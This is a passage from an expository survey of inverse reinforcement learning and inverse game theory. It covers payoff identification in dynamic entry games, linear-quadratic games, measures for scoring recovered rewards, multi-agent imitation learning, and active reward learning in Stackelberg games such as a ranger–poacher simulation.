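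The transition probabilities were unusually easy to estimate because shops that choose to open this year are next year's incumbents, which left only population growth to estimate from data. The costs below are percentages of a monopolist's yearly profit before fixed costs in a market of median size, 10,400 people. The last column shows how much of that profit the shop loses when one competitor opens.

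| Industry | Shops per 10,000 people | Fixed cost | Entry cost | Loss to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 14.6 | 59.0% | 35.7% | 7.1% |
| Petrol stations | 1.0 | 71.6% | 58.5% | 10.9% |
| Bookshops | 1.9 | 85.2% | 29.9% | 5.9% |
| Shoe shops | 0.9 | 77.2% | 31.1% | 10.1% |
| Fish shops | 0.7 | 74.2% | 54.2% | 11.4% |

Aguirregabiria and Mira conclude that there are so many restaurants mainly because their fixed costs are relatively low, and that competition has fairly weak effects in all five industries.

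The percentages depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Profit before fixed costs is proportional to the logarithm of population, which makes it zero in a market with one resident. If we count population in thousands, it is zero at 1,000 residents instead. A change in the fixed cost exactly offsets the difference, so the model fits equally well, but a restaurant's loss to a competitor rises from 7% to 28% and its fixed cost becomes negative. The order of the industries in each of those two columns stays the same, so the explanation for the number of restaurants is less sensitive to the choice of units than the claim about weak competition.

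Ratios that leave out this profit are safer. A first competitor lowers a monopolist's annual profit by about a fifth of the entry cost in four of the industries, and by about a third of the entry cost for shoe shops.

Including hidden market quality in the model also made a large difference. Without it, the model implied that competitors *increase* profits for petrol stations and shoe shops. Good locations attract many shops, and an analyst who can't see that a location is good may attribute its high profits to the competitors.

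### Identified but badly measured

Even when an exclusion restriction identifies payoffs, the estimates can be very imprecise if the rival behaves almost the same way in both situations. In the example with $D=1$ and $M=5$, suppose the rival opens 50% of the time in one situation and 51% in the other. The average profits are then 3.00 and 2.96. An error of 0.02 in either average changes the estimate of $M-D$ by 2, half its true value. When the rival opened 90% and 20% of the time, the same error changed the estimate by only 0.03.

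Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, separate this problem from identification. They consider a player whose payoffs stay the same while the analyst observes it under different transition probabilities and different rival policies. If the payoffs are unrestricted, the analyst needs at least two sets of transition probabilities to remove potential shaping, and at least

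$$\left\lceil\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal B|-1}{|\mathcal S|-1}\right\rceil$$

rival policies to separate the averages. With 10 states and five rival actions, that is six policies. New transition probabilities can't replace a missing policy. The bound also applies to Freihaut and Ramponi's separable rewards, and confirms that two environments are never enough to recover the full reward up to a constant.

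Liu and Lin's smallest example has two states, two actions per player and eight unknown payoffs. Three rival policies under one set of transition probabilities give six independent equations. Adding a second set raises this to seven, leaving only a constant undetermined.

The seven equations stay independent even when the three policies are almost identical, but the estimates get much worse. If rivals' policies vary a tenth as much, the analyst needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of a single rival, and about 10,000 times as much for an effect that depends on two rivals jointly. Observing more sets of transition probabilities doesn't improve these rates.

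Liu and Lin looked for such variation in records of American Airlines and Southwest on 241 US routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so the data contain little information about how American behaves when Southwest is inactive. On the scale of log choice ratios, even the best-measured payoff difference that depended on Southwest had a confidence interval about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Narrowing the interval to that range would take roughly 35 times as much information.

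They also criticise the usual confidence intervals, which treat the estimated transition probabilities and rivals' policies as exact. In a simulation with two rivals and 8,000 markets, these 95% intervals contained the true effect of a single rival in only 75% of runs. Liu and Lin's confidence sets, which account for the errors in those estimates, contained the true payoffs in 95% of runs.

### Linear-quadratic games

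Control engineers study games in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and costs are quadratic. Equilibrium policies are then usually linear as well. The analyst has to recover matrices of cost weights without knowing the system matrices, which contain the coefficients of that linear function for the next state.

The problem of untaken actions appears here too. Suppose a single number $x$ describes the state, one player chooses $u$, and the next state is $ax+bu$, with the other player's fixed policy included in $a$. The player minimises the total of $wx^2+u^2$, without discounting. The records show that it always chooses $u=-0.4x$ and that $x$ shrinks by 20% per step. Both $a=1$, $b=0.5$ and $a=1.2$, $b=1$ fit these records, but the weight $w$ is 0.2 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. Telling the pairs apart requires records of actions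 that depart from the usual policy.

Lian, Xue, Lewis and co-authors developed inverse methods that don't need the system matrices. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Expert-Learner Zero-Sum Games* (2023) considers a learner who imitates an expert while an opponent disturbs the system. The algorithm starts with a guess at the state-cost matrix, uses data to correct the learner's policy, and then updates the costs to match.

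The update needs the rate at which the learner's value changes, and calculating that rate normally requires the system matrices. Over a short recorded interval, however, the total change is the value at the end minus the value at the start. The data can come from any control policy that keeps the system stable, with random disturbances, so they can include the departures missing from the example above. Such a method needs sufficiently varied data but no model. It also fixes the cost of effort in advance and recovers only the state costs.

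Other papers recover costs for every player in general-sum games. *Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Linear-quadratic Dynamic Non-cooperative Games* (2023) does this in discrete time, first using known dynamics and then using trajectories. *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games* (2023) does it in continuous time and also estimates the effect of each player's control.

In *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, Ren and Kamgarpour (2025) let costs change over time, as when a driver worries less about a collision once the other car has passed. They assume known dynamics, estimate the policies by linear regression, and then recover the costs backwards from the last step. In their example with three state variables and one control per player, each step has 13 unknown cost parameters per player but only four equations. Requiring the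 state-cost matrix to be symmetric still leaves ten unknowns.

Ren and Kamgarpour prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the error in the costs is proportional to the error in the estimated policy. They measure the error in the costs from those their algorithm would choose if it knew the policy exactly, which needn't be the true costs. As written, the algorithm requires every unknown entry of the state-cost matrix to be positive, which would exclude a cost on the squared distance between two cars, $(x_1-x_2)^2$, because its cross term is negative.

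*Linear-Quadratic Discrete-Time Dynamic Games with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) addresses the computational obstacle when the costs are known by finding equilibria directly from recorded data. It lists noisy data and unknown objectives among the remaining problems.

Even if the system matrices were known and the scale of the costs were fixed, some ambiguity would remain, because a player may also care about the other's effort. If player 2 always chooses $u_2=-0.4x$, a cost of $u_2^2$ to player 1 equals $0.16x^2$. A total state cost of $0.2x^2$ could therefore mean that player 1 cares only about the state, or that it has a state cost of $0.04x^2$ and a cost of $u_2^2$ for player 2's effort. The two explanations fit equally well until player 2 changes its policy.

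## Does a recovered reward predict play against new opponents?

Many rewards in the earlier sections fit the recorded play perfectly and differ only in what they imply once an opponent changes its policy. Any of these rewards is enough to simulate the same players again. But replacing a player, or choosing a policy for the others to respond to, requires a reward that is also correct in situations nobody has recorded.

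### Four ways to score a reward

Each week, an established shop decides whether to run a sale, and a rival decides whether to open next door. The table gives the shop's reward, then the rival's.

| | Rival opens | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prices | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Sale | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |

Normal prices earn the shop 1 more than a sale whatever the rival does, so in the only Nash equilibrium the shop charges normal prices and the rival opens. Suppose the analyst sees this play, knows the shop's rewards and has to infer the rival's. A reward that makes opening worth 1 even during a sale fits the observed play, and so does the rival's true reward multiplied by 100.

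The most obvious way to score a recovered reward is by its distance from the true reward. The "always open" candidate has one wrong entry, off by 2, while the multiplied reward is off by as much as 99. Researchers also solve the recovered game and either compare the players' returns with the original ones or measure the solution's Nash gap in the true game. Both candidates score perfectly on both of these measures, because solving either one reproduces the play that the analyst saw.

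Now suppose the shop can announce how often it will run sales before the rival decides. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy $\mu$ and a follower sees it and chooses a response $\nu_\mu$. The true rival stays out if the shop runs sales in more than half of all weeks, so the shop can earn almost 2.5. An analyst who uses the "always open" reward expects the rival to open regardless and recommends normal prices, which earn 1. The difference of 1.5 is the *Stackelberg sub-optimality*, the loss to a leader who planned with the wrong reward:

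$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\mu)=\max_{\mu'}J_1(\mu',\nu_{\mu'})-J_1(\mu,\nu_\mu),$$

where $J_1$ is the leader's average reward. The multiplied reward leads to no loss at all.

The Nash gap and the Stackelberg loss can also rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose the shop runs a sale every week and the rival stays out. The Nash gap is 1, because the shop would gain by returning to normal prices if the rival's decision were fixed, and the Stackelberg loss is 0.5. The Nash equilibrium has a Nash gap of 0 and a Stackelberg loss of 1.5. Bergerault and colleagues argue that the Nash gap is suited to opponents who won't adapt to a change of policy, and the Stackelberg loss is suited to opponents who will.

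### Replacing an opponent

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a recovered reward still works when a player meets opponents with different goals. Like Reddy and colleagues, they solve a separate single-agent problem for each player. For one-shot games, they prove that if the recorded play is close to an equilibrium under the true rewards, the resulting play is too. The proof doesn't cover play against new opponents, and their Chicken example shows how badly such play can turn out.

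When two drivers meet at a crossing and only one swerves, the one who swerves gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 0, and if they crash they get −10 each. In the demonstrations, driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always goes straight. (The paper's table swaps the two drivers' rewards when only one swerves, but then this play would not be an equilibrium.) The method returned a reward for driver 1 that is 0.5 higher for swerving, and one for driver 2 that is 0.5 higher for going straight, whatever the other driver does. These rewards reproduce the demonstrations exactly. But if driver 2 follows its recovered reward against someone who never swerves, it will still go straight and get −10, when it would have got −1 by swerving.

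Fu and colleagues point out that the recovered game is cooperative, although in the original game each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. This was bound to happen because they allowed only rewards that don't depend on the other driver's action. A more flexible reward wouldn't have helped much, for the same reason as in the stag hunt.

They propose a stricter requirement, *player-agnostic rationality*. For every policy the opponents might play, the most a player could earn under the recovered reward must be close to the most it could earn under the true one. This compares the amounts earned, not the actions that earn them. In matching pennies, player 1 can earn at most $|2p-1|$ against an opponent who shows heads with probability $p$, and this stays true if we reverse the sign of player 1's reward. The reversed reward therefore passes the test, although it recommends the losing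 action against any opponent with $p\ne\tfrac12$. A recovered reward that adds 5 to every true reward fails the test, even though it changes nobody's behaviour. A better test would choose the best response under the recovered reward and measure how much it loses under the true one.

Their auction experiment comes close to this. Four bidders compete in a first-price auction, where the winner pays the highest bid. After the analyst has inferred player 1's reward, the three rivals' average valuations of the item fall by 1. The table shows player 1's average payoff.

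| Basis for player 1's strategy | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copy of the original strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Learned reward, neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Learned reward, one unknown valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The last row assumes that the analyst knows the auction's payment rule, so only one number has to be estimated from the demonstrations: how much player 1 values the item on average. This reward kept 99% of the true reward's payoff against the weaker rivals. The neural network had to learn the whole payoff function and kept only 79%, no better than copying.

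Fu and colleagues also tested their method on Keep-Away, the pursuit game from the neural-network experiments, with known dynamics. They estimated that no player could gain more than about 0.07 by deviating, compared with 41 under random play. The method did about as well as cloning on this measure, as they conclude, but the agent's return was clearly worse, at −6.5 compared with −3.9 for a cloned policy and −3.8 for the experts. Their search for profitable deviations used gradient ascent, so it may have missed some.

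### States that the experts never visit

If we can copy the experts accurately enough, we may not need the reward. Research on imitation learning shows when copying them is safe.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) considers a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns to coordinate people from an expert's past recommendations. It compares the learner with the expert in two ways. The *value gap* is how much worse off an agent is under the learner than under the expert if everyone follows the recommendations. The *regret gap* is how much more an agent could gain by disobeying the learner than by disobeying the expert.

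The regret gap can be large even when the value gap is zero. Suppose two shops keep their prices high and each earn 10 per week. A shop that undercuts the other earns 15 that week, but the other then starts a price war in which both earn 2 per week forever. At $\gamma=0.9$, undercutting is worth $15+18=33$ and keeping prices high is worth 100, so nobody undercuts and the recordings contain no price war. Now a learner takes over one shop and copies the recorded behaviour perfectly, but keeps its prices high even after the other shop undercuts it. The value gap is zero, but the other shop can now earn 15 every week, which is worth 150 instead of 100, so the regret gap is 50. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 500. The regret gap grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, as the Nash gap did in Freihaut and Ramponi's example of a badly chosen reward.

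Tang and colleagues prove that a perfect copy can leave a regret gap proportional to the number of steps $H$. To rule this out, they assume coverage, meaning that the experts spend at least a fraction $\beta$ of their time in every state. If the copy's average error is $\epsilon$, the regret gap is then at most of order

$$\frac{\epsilon\,u\,H}{\beta},$$

where $u$ limits how much one joint action can change a player's later return. The same bound applies to a form of inverse reinforcement learning that matches the experts' returns under every possible reward. This method has a better guarantee than cloning on the value gap, because practice in the environment lets it correct its own mistakes. Practice also shows where a deviation leads, but not what the experts would have done there.

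Tang and colleagues offer two algorithms that remove $\beta$ from the bound. MALICE gives more weight to recorded states that would become common after a deviation. BLADES queries the expert in those states, so it needs no coverage. But MALICE's weights can be as large as $1/\beta$, so it probably needs more data when coverage is poor. Both algorithms also sample games under every deviation they guard against. With ten states and five actions, one agent has $5^{50}$ possible deviations, so in practice the analyst would have to choose a short list. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

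*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) bounds the Nash gap of cloned policies directly. According to *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026), this bound depends on a concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the experts' data cover the states that a deviating player would reach. The coefficient can be infinite if a deviation leads to states the experts never visit, and it is generally too hard to compute. *Learning Equilibria from Data* and its follow-up, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025), reduce the gap by controlling the players in turn and steering them into uncertain states. Bergerault and colleagues object that nobody can control a real adversary that way.

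Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr show that the Nash gap is zero if the experts visit every state and the learner matches how often they take each joint action in each state. Neither condition is enough alone. In one of their examples, two players visit three states equally often whether or not their actions match. They earn an average of 2/3 per step if both always choose action 1 and lose 1 per step if their actions differ. A learner who matches only the state frequencies could choose differing actions at every step, and at $\gamma=0.9$ player 2 could then gain at least 16.7 by switching.

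With imperfect copies, the best case is a game in which each expert's policy is optimal whatever the others do. For $n$ players and an average cloning error of $\epsilon$, the Nash gap is then at most

$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For two players with an error of 0.01, the bound is 4 at $\gamma=0.9$, when the largest possible gap is 20. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 400, which exceeds the largest possible gap of 200 and so guarantees nothing. In other games, the bound needs an extra term for how far a player's best response moves when the others change slightly. The paper evaluates this term at $\epsilon$, but with more than two players it should be evaluated at $(n-1)\epsilon$, because the other players' errors add up. An error in only one rarely visited state can change the best response completely, so without further knowledge of the game this term may take its maximum value.

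Even an analyst who knows the whole game can't easily judge a copied policy by its matching error. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

With a correct reward, we could compute how a shop would behave in a price war that never happened and so isn't in the recordings. But Nash play doesn't identify the reward in the states a price war would reach, so the learner has to see how the other player responds to something new.

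### A follower who responds with noise

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi let the learner arrange this. In their one-shot game, a leader repeatedly commits to a policy $\mu$ and observes one action $b$ from a follower who knows $\mu$. The leader knows its own reward and assumes that the follower's is linear in known features, $R_2(a,b)=\phi(a,b)^\top\theta$. The follower responds with the same softmax as a QRE player:

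$$\nu_\mu(b)\propto\exp\big(\psi_\mu(b)^\top\theta/\lambda\big),\qquad \psi_\mu(b)=\sum_a\mu(a)\,\phi(a,b).$$

They assume the temperature $\lambda$ is known. An error in $\lambda$ changes only the scale of the recovered rewards, so the leader would still predict this follower correctly.

However, observing the follower's responses to one fixed policy may not be enough. Suppose the leader earns 1 whenever the follower chooses action 1. In the matching game, the follower gets 0.75 for matching the leader's action and 0.25 for mismatching. In the mismatching game, these rewards are reversed. If the leader randomises evenly, the follower chooses each action half the time in both games, so the leader can't tell them apart however many responses it observes. At $\lambda=1$, if the leader always chooses action 1, the follower chooses action 1 62% of the time in the matching game and 38% in the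 mismatching game. If the leader always chooses action 2, these percentages swap. Whatever policy the leader settles on, its Stackelberg losses in the two games add up to 0.245, so it loses at least 0.12 in one of them.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that every fixed policy has a pair of games like this, with a loss that depends only on the temperature. The pair is different for each policy. Any uneven policy would distinguish these two games but not some other pair.

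With unlimited data, the leader can avoid the problem by playing each of its actions alone for a while. This reveals, for each leader action, how much better one response is for the follower than another. The follower's rewards remain unknown up to a constant for each leader action, but that constant never affects its response. The leader thus creates the changes in opponent policy that the analyst must find in the data under Freihaut and Ramponi's rank condition for Markov games.

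*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) showed, according to Bergerault and colleagues, that a noisy follower is more informative than an exactly rational one, and that the amount of data needed doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of actions. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) also chooses the leader's policies actively, but proves only that its estimates eventually converge, whereas Bergerault and colleagues also give a convergence rate.

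### Choosing which policy to try

The leader estimates $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, taking into account the policy it was using each time. It then has to decide which policy will teach it most. The standard measure is the Fisher information,

$$\mathcal I_\mu(\theta)=\frac1{\lambda^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{b\sim\nu_\mu}\big[\psi_\mu(b)\big].$$

If the follower has two actions and chooses one with probability $p$, the information is $p(1-p)/\lambda^2$ times the squared difference between the actions' features. A policy is informative if the follower's actions have different features and the follower is nearly indifferent between them. For the same difference in features, observing a choice with 50:50 odds gives about 25 times as much information as observing one with 99:1 odds.

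Let $G$ be the total information collected so far, and $\hat\theta$ the current estimate. The algorithm picks the policy that maximises

$$\mathrm{Trace}\big(G^{-1}\,\mathcal I_\mu(\hat\theta)\big).$$

Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ favours policies that reveal more about the weights the leader still knows little about. In one of Bergerault and colleagues' test games, only one of the leader's actions affects the follower. The algorithm quickly learned to use that action, whereas random policies did poorly, and did worse as the number of other actions grew. With ten actions, a policy that plays them all equally often gives only about a fortieth of the information per round.

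The same measure bounds the Stackelberg loss. An error in $\theta$ causes the leader no loss if it doesn't affect the predicted responses to the truly best policy and to the one the leader chooses. The selection rule doesn't use the leader's reward, so the data remain useful if the leader's goals change.

The difficulty is that the information depends on the unknown $\theta$, so a bad early estimate can point the leader towards the wrong policies. The theory therefore requires a warm-up, in which the leader follows a fixed plan of exploration. If $S$ limits the length of $\theta$ and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, the warm-up takes on the order of

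$$\frac S\lambda\,e^{2S/\lambda}\,|\mathcal B|\,d^2\log\frac1\delta$$

observations, where $d$ is the number of features. After $K$ further observations, the Stackelberg loss is at most of order

$$R_{\max}\,d\,\sqrt{\frac{1+S/\lambda}{K}},$$

up to logarithms, where $R_{\max}$ is the leader's largest reward in absolute value.

No algorithm can improve on the rate of $K^{-1/2}$. Bergerault and colleagues construct games in which only one of the leader's $d$ actions makes the follower slightly more likely to do what the leader wants. If the effect is small enough, $K$ observations can't reliably reveal which action it is, and the expected loss in the worst of these games is at least $\tfrac1{44}R_{\max}\sqrt{d/K}$. The upper and lower bounds agree on $K$ but not on $d$: the upper one grows with $d$ and the lower one with $\sqrt d$. (The paper also gives an upper bound of order $\sqrt{d/K}$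 for the average loss, but this doesn't follow from its theorem.)

### Rangers and poachers

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from recorded elephant movements. The rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher who knows the probability of each schedule chooses among 23 places. A place is worth more to the poacher if it has more animals, and it loses up to two thirds of its value if rangers patrol it. The reward has three unknown weights, for the animals, the patrols and the combination of the two.

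The experiments compared the active method with random patrol policies and with methods that learn from recorded equilibrium play, including the least-squares estimator for zero-sum games. Across 50 runs with up to 1,600 observed poacher actions, the active method did about as well as the best alternative, or better. Its advantage over methods that learn from recordings was clearest when the rangers used the recovered reward for new goals, such as protecting particular areas. For the original goal, maximum likelihood on recorded play did nearly as well.

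This experiment shows that well-chosen patrol policies identify the poacher's three weights faster. It doesn't really test the impossibility result. Each policy gives 22 equations for those weights, so even a fixed policy would usually identify them.

The guarantee doesn't cover the experiment either. With the simulation's temperature and true weights, the formula requires a warm-up of roughly 290,000 observations at $\delta=0.05$, ignoring any hidden constants. Bergerault and colleagues used a warm-up of either 50 observations or none, and the choice made little difference. The exponential term may be an artefact of the proof, but it would be much larger for a more precise follower, since halving the temperature multiplies the required warm-up by more than 360.

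A real park would raise other problems. The theory evaluates only the final patrol policy, so it doesn't count the animals that poachers kill while the rangers experiment. It also assumes that the poacher responds to each policy separately, but poachers who realised that the rangers were learning could avoid their favourite places for a while and return once the patrols had moved elsewhere.

All the theorems concern one-shot games with linear rewards. Bergerault and colleagues call dynamic games an open problem because the leader would have to explore states as well as policies, and because a follower who plans ahead reveals its reward only through whole trajectories.

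### Learning while playing a Markov game

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, study Markov games but give a different kind of guarantee. In interactive inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers the expert's reward while playing with the expert. Earlier versions assumed that the learner's and expert's rewards are identical or opposed, but Mao and colleagues allow any relationship between them.

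Their algorithm, BISIRL, has two nested loops. The inner loop fits a reward for the expert by maximum likelihood, using games the expert and learner have just played. The outer loop changes the learner's policy to increase the learner's return, accounting for how a new policy changes the expert's behaviour and so the inferred reward. It estimates the effect of a change by shifting all the parameters in a random direction, then in the opposite one, and solving the game again each time. The algorithm solves the game by reinforcement learning, so it needs an environment to interact with but not the transition probabilities.

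Mao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the outer objective shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of optimisation rounds. The Stackelberg loss has a similar rate, but in the number of observations. A small gradient doesn't guarantee an accurate reward or a good policy. The analysis also assumes that each pair of rewards leads to a single pair of policies and that the likelihood problem is convex, and neither assumption always holds in general-sum games.

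The table shows the learner's return in four simulated environments. In the deception task, two cooperating agents, treated as one learner, try to hide a target's location from an adversary.

| Environment | True rewards known | BISIRL | Assumes a shared reward | Learns from fixed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception task | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft, two allies | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
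| Robot and human | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Network security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

BISIRL came within 5% of the results obtained with known rewards in all four environments. The method that assumes a shared reward did equally well only in StarCraft, where the players share one.

In the deception task, the learner scored far higher with the two less accurate methods than with the true rewards. Mao and colleagues compute both players' policies from the recovered rewards, so a learner that misjudges the adversary's goal plays against an adversary that pursues that mistaken goal. A score near 5.03 suggests that the recovered rewards are accurate, but it doesn't measure how well the learner would play against the real adversary or a new one.
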